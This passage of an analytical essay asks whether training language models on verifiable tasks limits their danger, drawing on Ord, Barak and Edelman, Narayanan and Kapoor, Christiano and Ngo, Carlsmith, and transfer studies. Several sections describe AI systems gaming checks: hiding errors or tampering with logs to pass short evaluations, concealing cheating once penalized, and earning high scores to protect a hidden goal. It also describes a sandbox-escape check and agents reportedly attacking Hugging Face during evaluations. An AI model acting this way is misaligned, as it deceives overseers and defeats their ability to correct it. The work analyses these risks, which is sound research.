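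Byrnes suggests a test. Suppose Alice has been working on a project for months, and her employer replaces her with Bob, a capable generalist. If Bob can read her notes, talk to her briefly and carry on smoothly, Byrnes expects language models to manage the task too, however long it is. Moving a large program into another programming language might pass this test. The launch in Brazil probably would not, because Bob would lack Alice's knowledge of which distributor's promises to discount and how a delay at customs affected the opening of the second shop.

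The underlying claim is that a model can't acquire new understanding from what it reads while in use. Byrnes defends it with a thought experiment in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context window and asking it difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail.

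His reason is that, for every token it writes, a model passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, each of which can build only on the layers below. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and a model new to the subject needs more such steps than its layers allow. Writing notes doesn't help, on this view, because the notes are more text about concepts the model lacks. A student with the same books would take weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so her notes from the first week would make sense to her in the second.

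The main reply in that discussion was that writing gets around the limit on layers. Whatever the top layer has computed can go into the next words, which the bottom layer then takes as input. A model could write explanations suited to itself, and reinforcement learning could reward good ones. The respondent agreed that current models would fail the test and that training this ability through rewards would be inefficient, but thought further scaling could produce it. Nobody in the exchange reported running the experiment.

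Linear algebra is also a demanding example. The bicycle company's knowledge consists mostly of new facts in familiar terms, such as that a distributor refused exclusive rights, and a model can read these without learning a new concept. Byrnes's argument is weaker there, though the facts could still have too many connections for a model to handle. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use stored notes more successfully, but one of them, Kimi K2.5, still treats a note as important when it is irrelevant to the task.

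### How much a result can teach

The difficulty of learning from real ventures can be put in numbers. Information theory measures the information in a result by how much uncertainty it removes, and one bit is the amount in the toss of a fair coin. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, a pass or fail carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At *p* = 0.5 this comes to exactly 1 bit, the maximum. At *p* = 0.01 it comes to about 0.08 bits, because failure is what everyone expected and nearly every result confirms it.

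The table compares a large training run in mathematics with an implausibly large programme of real ventures. The figures are illustrative.

| | Mathematics attempts | One-year ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that succeed | 50% | 1% |
| Information per result | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Total | 10,000,000 bits | about 800 bits |

The mathematics run yields about 12,000 times as much information. Most of the gap comes from the number of attempts and the rest from the success rate. If half the ventures succeeded, the gap would shrink to a factor of 1,000, and the developer would still have to pay for 10,000 companies and wait a year.

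In reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used, what happens during an attempt affects learning only through the final score. Someone who founds a company that fails learns far more than the fact that it failed, because they have watched customers, read the accounts and seen a partner break an agreement. Grading the outcome by profit would add some information, but Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that a model could generally extract more than a few useful bits from each attempt at a task with partial scores.

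Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the right answer. Each token can provide at most about 16 bits of information, enough to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits late in training, when the model can guess most tokens.

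A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass or fail, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens for software tasks that take people an hour or two, which brings the figure below a millionth of a bit per token. Overall, he estimates that reinforcement learning reduces what a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The loss grows with the length of the task. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's point that a model practising on month-long projects would get a single bit from each.

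Reasoning models have plainly improved, so Ord suggests that the drawback of reinforcement learning is a lack of breadth. When agents were trained on Atari video games, practice on one game usually interfered with another, though DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had hoped it would make others easier to learn. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, so a gain in one area usually came with gains elsewhere. Reinforcement learning concentrates on what developers select, and Ord expects fewer surprise abilities as its share of training grows.

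He calls this a hypothesis, and his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from either kind of training. They also treat every bit as equally valuable, though the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board takes many bits to specify and is worth almost nothing.

### When a few bits are enough

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who at first agreed with Ord, now thinks the low bit count explains less than it seems to. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining can't do. He argues that this is because the bits are more relevant to the task. A pass or fail reflects only whether the task succeeded, whereas pretraining pushes a model to predict every word, and most words have little to do with success.

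Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that reinforcement learning can improve a model's arithmetic while changing very little in it. They froze a Qwen model with more than seven billion parameters and let training adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning on school arithmetic problems raised its score from 76 to 91 percent, while imitating worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83 percent. The model may have been trained on similar problems in pretraining, so part of the gain could have come from recovering something it had already learned.

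*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines, avoids that problem by using a Llama model for its main comparison. In reinforcement learning, training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as retraining the whole model. The company had predicted this from how little information the training provides. Its run on competition mathematics had 320,000 attempts, each providing at most one bit, for a total of at most 40 kilobytes.

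Storing a change takes much less information than finding it, so this result is less encouraging for the ventures than it sounds. The 10,000 companies in the table would yield about 800 bits, which is more than the 208 bits (26 bytes) needed to store the change. But Morris and colleagues used 90,000 attempts to find it, going through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, and the model could already do most school arithmetic.

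Millidge accepts this limit. Reinforcement learning can teach a task only if the model is already close to doing it, so developers first train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. He says reinforcement learning then suddenly improves performance on that task, with little effect on others or slight harm to them. His reply to Ord therefore explains why RLVR works so well on tasks close to what the verifier checks, but gives no reason to expect the skill to transfer further.

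### Learning after release

Patel himself thinks the missing information could come from use. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he writes that between 30 and 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power goes to running models for customers, and that the models learn almost nothing from this work, even though it is where they are used in real organizations and make real mistakes. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week and then receive a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, the developer would build what the AI had learned into the model's parameters.

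One way to do this is on-policy self-distillation, in which the developer trains the original model to match the predictions the same model makes after accumulating a week of context. This needs no outside verifier and gives a signal at every token, whereas RLVR gives one at the end. But the model must have learned the right things during the week, which Byrnes doubts it can do. The thumbs up also measures the user's satisfaction, and a user in the first week of a Brazilian launch doesn't yet know how the launch will turn out.

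Existing systems that learn from use are much narrower. Cursor, a programming tool, updates its text-completion model from more than 400 million requests a day, but those requests only show which suggested edits programmers accept. Changing a model's parameters still takes far more data than one company's work provides. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper on combining written feedback with parameter updates, reports up to three times the efficiency of reinforcement learning alone on reasoning tasks, but a threefold gain would do little to close a data gap as large as the one between ventures and mathematics.

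Millions of copies of an AI working at once could gain more experience than any person does. Patel expects diminishing returns here too, since the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, leaving little for the millionth to discover. He predicts real progress on learning from experience by 2030 but thinks matching people at it may take another five to ten years.

His more speculative idea is that a model could build a simulator of its situation and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, learned this way. After two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice given the same time, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step of the real one. Atari games have fixed rules that a system can work out from play, but a simulated Brazilian market would contain the model's guesses about how distributors behave. If the simulated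 distributors kept promises that real ones would break, a million rounds of practice would train the model to rely on those promises.

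## The argument that verifiers limit danger

If training with a verifier improves a model mainly on tasks similar to those the verifier can check, the need for a verifier might also make this kind of training fairly safe. A model that has practised on proofs and software tests would get very good at both, but hardly any better at manipulating a company or a government. Several writers have defended parts of this argument.

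1. Training selects only for differences that its signal can detect.
2. Signals cheap enough for training exist only for short, self-contained tasks.
3. The planning that makes an AI system dangerous is skill at steering long, contested events that happen once.
4. Skill does not reach far beyond the tasks that training selected for.
5. So training on verifiable tasks does not produce dangerous planners.

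Step 1 is close to a mathematical fact. Under the RLVR objective given earlier, the best possible model would assign each attempt a probability of

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(v(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Two attempts that both pass have the same *v*, so ideal training keeps the ratio between their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes one correct proof 3 percent of the time, a different correct proof 1 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. If β is small, ideal training almost eliminates the failures, and the two proofs then appear about 75 and 25 percent of the time.

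The same formula shows that step 1 rules out little. Training leaves alone any habit that doesn't affect the score, so such habits from pretraining can survive. Real networks also use the same parameters for many tasks, so rewarding one habit can strengthen another that the verifier does not check. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and step 4 gives one answer.

Step 2 is empirical too, and it becomes less true whenever someone builds a way to check longer tasks with fewer resources. Step 3 includes the claim that an AI system can't do great harm without this particular skill. That claim is factual, even though the step looks like a definition. Optimists and sceptics about transfer disagree about step 4, which controlled studies can test directly.

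### Short-term goals and a chaotic world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman came close to making the whole argument in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022). They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades, but doubted that it would gain a similar advantage in long-term strategy.

Barak and Edelman distinguish AI systems by the length of their goals. Designing a bridge, writing software or choosing shares for next week is a short-term goal, because people can judge the product on its own merits. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. They argue that people would lose control only if, in several key fields, the only powerful AIs were those with long-term goals.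 Otherwise, people using short-term AIs could compete with a powerful AI that had long-term goals. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and they doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

One reason is that chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead. Elaborate weather models beat simple ones over the first few days, but their advantage shrinks in longer forecasts until both do about as well as the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of strategy, where the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict. They also cite Swedish army tests, on which men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and men who became chief executives of the largest firms about 0.85 above. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to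 leadership, the executives would come from the extreme top of the range.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the inference from test scores the essay's weakest point. Executives also need experience and abilities that such tests measure poorly, and companies don't always choose the best candidate. He thought executives' high pay and above-average scores were, if anything, evidence that ability matters in the job.

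The point about chaos is sounder but has a limit. *The Power of Intelligence* agrees that chaos puts a ceiling on some predictions, but adds that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact course isn't. An insurer makes money without knowing which shops will burn down next year. A planner can also manage with less prediction by collecting money, allies and other resources that are useful however events turn out.

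Barak and Edelman's other reason is that it is hard to train systems on long tasks. If a system receives its reward only after a long series of actions, and any action may lead to a dead end, the chance of reaching an informative reward shrinks exponentially with the number of actions, just as the chance of finishing a long task without a mistake does. They concluded that developers would train powerful systems on short-term objectives, which fairly describes RLVR as DeepSeek practised it. They also wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and similar settings, but reasoning models have since made that judgment out of date.

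Barak and Edelman see no reason to expect long-term goals from a system whose training rewarded each task separately and never the sum over many tasks. Their example is an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests. After release, it also writes the tests for its own future work, so it could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and pass easily from then on. They think the worry that it would do this is unfounded, and they compare it to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to predict the next word. GPT-3 could have accepted a few bad predictions at the start to make its own text very predictable by writing "blah" over and over, but it did not.

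The example works for sabotage that sacrifices something now for a later gain. It doesn't cover a faulty test that raises the score on the current task, which per-task training does reward. Pursuing a short-term goal can also have large effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its agents' actions in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were a by-product of trying to solve cybersecurity evaluations.

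### Tasks outside the simulator

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provides much of the evidence for step 2. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. That cycle took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

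Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to be normal for consequential work that nobody can simulate. Like Patel and Byrnes, they point to knowledge that exists only inside one organization. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and they doubt that societies will, or should, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. They also warn against reading too much into test scores. GPT-4 reportedly reached the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge, while preparing a court filing involves choices that good lawyers disagree about.

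Their case against superhuman strategists starts from chess, where people lose to machines because people calculate slowly. In slides for a talk, Narayanan distinguishes this computational limit from limits intrinsic to the task, as in writing, and from limits on available knowledge, as in medical research. He argues that most tasks aren't like chess, and that in many of them the outcome is partly random and trained people already perform near the best possible level.

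This leads to two predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and it will not outperform them at persuading others to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on existing persuasion experiments, in which subjects stood to lose at most something like a £20 bonus given to charity. A critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, disputes both predictions. The predictions matter to step 3 because a planner needs forecasting and persuasion when other people stand in its way.

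Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept the argument's conclusion, though. They expect AI capabilities to increase indefinitely. They hope to use audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep capable systems from gaining power, by which they mean a system's ability to change its surroundings.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underplayed jaggedness, the unevenness of AI ability from one field to another, and so underestimated how fast models could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They think events have supported their expectation of gradual change, since agents were caught misbehaving while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their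 tracks.

The admission about jaggedness exposes a weakness in step 3. A model can be dangerous if it learns just one dangerous task that is easy to simulate, and hacking appears to be such a task. This holds even though most consequential tasks may well be hard to simulate and slow to learn.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano draws nearly the opposite lesson from the need for measurable rewards. In *What Failure Looks Like*, he describes a future in which people get what they measure instead of what they want. Developers don't understand how their systems reach decisions, so they select them by trial and error, keeping those that score well. That works for goals they can score. A police force that wanted less crime and selected its AI this way might get fewer reports of crime instead.

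In the comments on Richard Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano argued that firms, governments and people pursue a mixture of objectives, and that those with easily measured objectives tend to succeed and so control a growing share of resources. So far, they have relied almost entirely on human reasoning to pursue both measurable and unmeasurable objectives. AI would add a great deal of reasoning that is easier to apply to the measurable ones. On this view, a verifier determines what is optimized but does not limit how strong the optimization is.

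He contrasted a social media feed that happens to make politics more polarized with a company that shows random users different versions of a page and keeps whichever scores best. The feed isn't steering toward polarization, since a larger or better feed would not be more effective at increasing it. The company is much closer to steering. If it ran the same procedure on more users and over longer periods, it would push society toward whatever raises the score.

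The economist Daron Acemoglu makes a milder version of this argument in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026). He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He blames the recent security breaches on training that relentlessly optimizes for imperfect measures such as user approval and task-completion rates, and he wants narrower applications with carefully chosen measures.

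### Ngo and Christiano on what carries over

Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had the exchange with Christiano in the GPT-3 era, well before reasoning models. He agreed that developers can't train by trial and error on tasks that take years to score. He expected them to teach good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and let it transfer to slow ones. He then asked why the system would favour easily measured goals in the slow tasks, where nobody had trained it on any measure.

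Christiano replied that the aim might carry over along with the reasoning. If developers train a system to predict well 1, 10 and 100 minutes ahead, one would expect it to try to predict well 1,000 minutes ahead. If they train it to get high rewards in a wide range of simulated environments, it might try to get high rewards in the real world. He called both questions wide open.

He also listed ways a planner that could handle 100-day plans might come to handle 10,000-day plans. It could gather money and other flexible influence, and leave the next decision to a slightly shorter plan made tomorrow. It could apply a short-range predictor repeatedly, or deduce what a longer plan requires. Or it could group months into years, as it had learned to group seconds into minutes and days into weeks. Training on gradually longer tasks would eliminate methods that fail as tasks grow. Many of the remaining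 methods would pursue goals closely related to the ones they had pursued on short tasks.

Ngo objected that a longer version of a task is often a different task. Reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so a system could hardly extend one goal into the other. He argued that a system could instead learn to follow instructions from thousands of varied tasks, and that this habit has no particular bias toward what is easy to measure. Christiano answered that a natural version of following instructions is doing whatever the person giving them would rate highly. The two behaviors differ when a system can fool that person, and seeking high ratings then earns more reward.

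Ngo thought developers would still be able to tell the difference, because they use two kinds of measurement. Training needs feedback a vast number of times, so each piece of feedback has to use few resources. Measurements of a released system's performance can use far more. Another participant suggested 1,000 to 10,000 times more, since people need to make them only once. These measurements can also cover much longer periods. A company might train an AI manager on reviews of its first week and judge the released version on a year's results. A system that had learned only to please the first-week reviewers would probably do badly over the year. If the released version did well, Ngo reasoned, it must have learned either something close to the intended goal or a very particular kind of score-seeking.

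Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of measurement to be smaller. He thought it was realistic to collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. A month is more than two million times as long as a second, but two years is only 24 times as long as a month, so a method that could extend from a second to a month might well extend to two years. He also expected developers to deliberately design easy-to-collect feedback that led to good results on the harder-to-collect kind. Above all, he saw weekly and yearly reviews as the same sort of measurement, differing in how hard they were to obtain. What people really want is harder even to define, and systems that do well for a year might still go wrong over a century.

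Ngo and Christiano ended closer to agreement than they began. Ngo withdrew his post's original interpretation of Christiano. He found the broad form of score-seeking, in which a model does whatever would earn a high rating, more plausible than the narrow form about crime reports. He still thought good intentions were the more natural result, because a model early in training has learned a lot about what people want and little about how its reward is computed. Christiano put the chance of a good outcome at somewhere between 25 and 75 percent if people really tried. He worried that no test could show which aim a system had acquired, since a system with either aim would appear to behave well for a long time.

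Christiano has since become more definite, arguing in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. That counts against Ngo's hope that good intentions would form first. But neither man's position in the exchange supports the argument that verifiers limit danger, because both took seriously the possibility that reasoning learned on short tasks would extend to long ones. They disagreed about which goals models would develop alongside that reasoning.

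### Harmful goals with cheap checks

Some dangerous goals are very easy to verify, contrary to the assumption in step 3. FrontierCyber, a test from the security company Irregular, gives a model a goal and a starting point on real phones, databases or networks with their ordinary defences in place. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) calls a complete win "simple to confirm", because the model either recovers a hidden piece of text or forces the system into a specified state. Partial success is harder to grade, but Irregular can check for some of it. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone where the model should be confined to the browser. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has almost certainly got out of the browser.

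Irregular built this to measure models, but a developer could use the same check as a reward. Much of the software that attackers target can also be reset. Hacking therefore meets the conditions that make mathematics and code suitable for RLVR, so if the argument is right, training should make models good at hacking too.

Making money is a less clear case. A program can read a bank balance instantly, but an agent can't practise a fraud a thousand times on the same victim, so the task is verifiable but not what Patel calls "grindable". However, Christiano pointed out in the exchange with Ngo that firms already use short-term measures of income and growth to guide themselves toward long-term success. Those measures work because money earned this month is useful next month, whatever the plan turns out to require.

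### Feedback while working

An agent can still get feedback during a dangerous event, after its training has ended. A hostile takeover of a company happens once, but it consists of hundreds of messages, offers and payments, many of which get some response within hours. If it sees these responses, the agent can drop a failing approach and try another. This helps only to the extent that early responses predict the final result.

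In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows what step-by-step feedback might achieve. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year. They have no idea how, but they can recognize a good next step when they see one. They ask an AI for one step at a time, as the bicycle company might every Monday, and reward it when the step is good. The AI optimizes only for the reward for its next suggestion. Together they may still reach a distant goal that the person could not have reached alone.

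Carlsmith considers this good news because people might get superhuman help with long projects from systems that have no long-term goals. If the person misjudges the steps, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, which is much better than a plan to seize power. But he also gives several reasons for doubt. Some necessary tasks may be too hard for people to check even one step at a time. Developers may be unable to confine a model to short-term goals. Systems trained directly on long-term goals might outcompete systems built this way, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.

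Barak and Edelman could welcome the example, because they expected short-term AIs to give people strategic help. But it also makes step 5 much less reassuring, because people can use a model's answers to pursue long-term goals even if its training rewarded only short answers. The person asking for the next step might want to defraud pensioners, and a simple program could do the asking. In an online discussion of o1 and o3, one participant thought the usual fears were "not fully in play", because OpenAI had trained these models to give correct answers rather than to accomplish things in the world. The participant still expected people to turn such models into agents, with little more than a prompt telling them to keep pursuing a goal and use certain tools.

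### Planning against the verifier

The verifier is part of the world, and a capable model can make plans that exploit its weaknesses, so it is not simply the fixed boundary assumed in this argument. In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano explained how exploiting those weaknesses could lengthen a model's plans.

A company wants an AI to write code for its website. The company could read the code, ask the AI to explain each decision and reward good explanations. Or it could run the code, watch what happens in the first hour and reward good results. Running the code usually gives a better picture of its quality, so companies will be tempted to rely on results. But rewarding results also rewards code that hides errors, deletes complaints or tampers with the logs, provided the effect lasts an hour.

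Weeks later the company discovers the tampering by talking to customers, labels those cases as failures and trains on them. The AI might learn to stop tampering, or it might learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, a system built for hour-long tasks has reason to think weeks ahead. Selection could have the same effect even if no system learns anything new. If 5 percent of a company's AI systems have long-term goals and avoid getting caught, and the other 95 percent take every short-term opportunity to cheat, a company that removes the systems it catches cheating will keep the 5 percent.

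Christiano's wild guess was a 40 percent chance that this would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the techniques of the time. In his 2026 lectures, he says that part of the pattern has appeared, because models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalize cheating. That is evidence of better concealment, which doesn't require planning weeks ahead.

Barak replied that a sensible company would divide the work among several AIs. One would propose a feature and name a simple measure it should improve, such as how fast a page loads. Another would write the code, and a third would be rewarded for finding bugs. People could check the loading time without understanding the code. Christiano liked the design but thought its success depended on how much more the AIs knew than the people in charge. He compared the arrangement to laypeople refereeing a dispute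 between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day.

Another objection was that tampering harms the company that uses the AI, so the company has a strong reason to fix it, unlike a factory whose pollution harms other people. The reply was that the easiest fix is to penalize bad behaviour until it is no longer visible, which can look the same from outside as eliminating it. How often companies would settle for that fix depends on management as much as on machine learning.

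In Christiano's other mechanism, step 1 counts against the conclusion. A model in training that already has a long-term goal may predict that low scores would lead training to change that goal, and so earn high scores to protect it. Very many long-term goals would lead to this behaviour, and the verifier can't distinguish any of them from an honest wish to solve the problem. Christiano called this speculative and gave it a 25 percent chance of becoming a serious and stubborn problem soon enough to matter. Barak and Edelman had allowed that short training episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, though they expected avoiding this to be easier than aligning a system deliberately built to pursue such goals.

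### The weaker conclusion

The argument does not guarantee a limit on danger, but it is partly right. Practice on short, checkable tasks does not directly reward a model for steering long, contested, one-off events. A model that can do so must have learned the skill from pretraining, transfer from other tasks, or feedback while working. This gives some reason to expect the skill to develop later and less evenly than programming skill. The delay should be longest where nobody can easily check whether the goal has been met or rehearse the attempt, as in winning an election or governing a country. There may be almost no delay for breaking into computers.

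The delay also depends on what developers build. Each simulated company or year-long record of decisions they turn into a training environment makes step 2 less true. The surviving claim is only about skill, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that does learn to plan over years will have the aims its developers intended.

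## Controlled studies of transfer

Researchers can test directly whether training on checkable problems improves a model at anything else. They take a model whose parameters are public, train it only on problems they have chosen, and compare its scores on tests outside the training set before and after training. The drawback is that most published studies of this kind use small models and short training runs.

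### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 public reasoning models that do well at mathematics. Many were no better at other subjects than the models they were built from, and some were worse. The training method made the biggest difference. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. All the public models trained this way got worse at tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, while all but one of those trained by reinforcement learning (RL) improved.

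Public models differ in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They used 47,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model with little training beyond pretraining. They trained one copy of the model on the problems with RL, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another copy to imitate a larger Qwen model's correct solutions to the same problems.

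| Test (percent correct) | Before training | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (health-care exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
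| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the RL copy kept its other abilities. Huan and colleagues attribute this to how much each method changes the model. When they asked for a resignation email with a title in a particular format, RL had noticeably changed the model's predictions for only 14 of the tokens in the reply. Imitation had changed 158, and the imitation copy's reply went back and forth over the instructions until it was repeating the same text. RL evidently does less damage, but this doesn't show that skill at mathematics helps elsewhere.

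To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues define a Transferability Index. They average the relative improvement over a group of tests and divide it by the same average for mathematics:

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i}{s_i}-1\right),\qquad \text{index}=100\cdot\frac{G}{G_{\text{mathematics}}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tests in the group, and *s*<sub>i</sub> and *a*<sub>i</sub> are the scores on test *i* before and after training. An index of 100 means the other tests improved proportionally as much as mathematics did. The RL copy's index was about 80 for other kinds of reasoning and 29 for tests that need little reasoning.

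The index is very sensitive to low starting scores, so these numbers may overstate transfer. A public RL model with 1.5 billion parameters has an index of 104.5 on the tests that need little reasoning, which would suggest that its gains in mathematics carried over in full. This value comes mainly from increases from 0.3 to 1.3 percent on CoQA and from 1.1 to 2.1 percent on a test of spotting false statements. The model's scores on the other two tests fell. The index also becomes very large when mathematics scores barely improve. For example, a second imitation run, which used shorter solutions from the teacher, has an index of 741.5 on other reasoning.

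The main experiment has the same problem. Removing ACPBench from the RL copy's index lowers the figure for other reasoning from about 80 to 15, and removing CoQA lowers the second figure from 29 to 5. Plain score differences are a better guide, and they show solid improvement in science and programming but very little in health care or instruction following.

ACPBench matters most here because it is the planning test. Its multiple-choice questions cover actions and their effects in 13 standard planning problems, such as whether an action is possible in a given situation. The rise from 10.7 to 65.4 percent after training only on mathematics is weaker evidence of transfer to planning than the size of the gain suggests, because 10.7 percent is worse than guessing among four options. Before that training, the model was probably failing to answer in the expected form, which almost any further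 training would fix. Imitation raised the score slightly more than RL did, and Alibaba's own general-purpose version of the model scores 64.3 percent when it answers without a long chain of thought.

A larger public model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, provides better evidence. RL raised its ACPBench score from 42.1 to 86.1 percent, while an ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model of the same size scores 72.1 percent. Some of the 14-point difference may be real improvement at planning, but only in a closed world, where the questions supply the rules, no other agent interferes, and there is an answer key. In Brazil, the electric bicycle company would have to plan without supplied rules or an answer key, and other agents would interfere.

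### Where the gains stop

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Breaking Barriers*. In the first half of their study, they compared 18 public models before and after RL training on 16 tests of mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers law, medicine, finance and checking claims against tables. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere.

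The averages are a poor guide to RL's effect on a typical model because results varied widely between models. Two models from a single project, Absolute Zero, gained 30 and 25 points in the field they were trained on. Outside that field, the smaller one lost 23 points and the larger one gained 24. The other 16 models lost about 0.2 points on average in the fields they were trained on.

In the second, cleaner half of the study, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained only on mathematics, one only on programming and one only on knowledge-intensive questions from many subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else combined. It improved at programming, so the loss came from law, medicine and the other knowledge-intensive tests. The programming copy also got worse on those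 tests.

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning and vanish where the patterns differ. But the copy they trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved at mathematics and got significantly worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. If direct practice on such questions doesn't help, the fact that mathematics training doesn't help either is only weak evidence against transfer. A model this small may not know enough law or medicine for better reasoning to matter. Huan and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since a larger model that improved greatly at mathematics gained only 2.6 points on HeadQA, a test made of health-care exam questions.

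The result also depends on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with a Llama model from Meta, performance outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. They treat this as the same finding because the gap between gains inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points in both runs. But performance outside mathematics fell in the first run, so the two runs differ on whether skill transfers at all. The gap did widen during training, as the sceptics would predict.

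*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) introduced GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six areas: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Training on other areas readily improved the model's performance in mathematics, programming and science, but its performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little without training in those areas.

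Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Models see a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so training in other areas can bring out ability they already have in these subjects. They see far fewer logic puzzles. On this account, whether reasoning practice helps a model plan a market launch depends on how much it learned about market launches in pretraining. The business histories in pretraining text rarely record what a manager knew and expected at each step. Simulation, the area closest to predicting the consequences of an action, was also one of the three that needed direct practice.

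### Mathematics against conversation

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a comparison model on tasks that lack a verifier. They could therefore measure how much of the benefit of that training a model can get from mathematics instead, which Huan and Hu could not do without such a comparison. They also separated the source of the problems from the source of the reward, which usually change together.

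Their main experiments started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with four billion parameters. Each run used the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts from one of three sources or a mixture. The first source was competition mathematics. The second, "Web", had questions with known answers in many subjects, mostly science and engineering. The third was open-ended chat, with requests such as recommending affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model.

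Yin and colleagues then tested conversation with AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model. The scores are percentage win rates, weighted or adjusted for length.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
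| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
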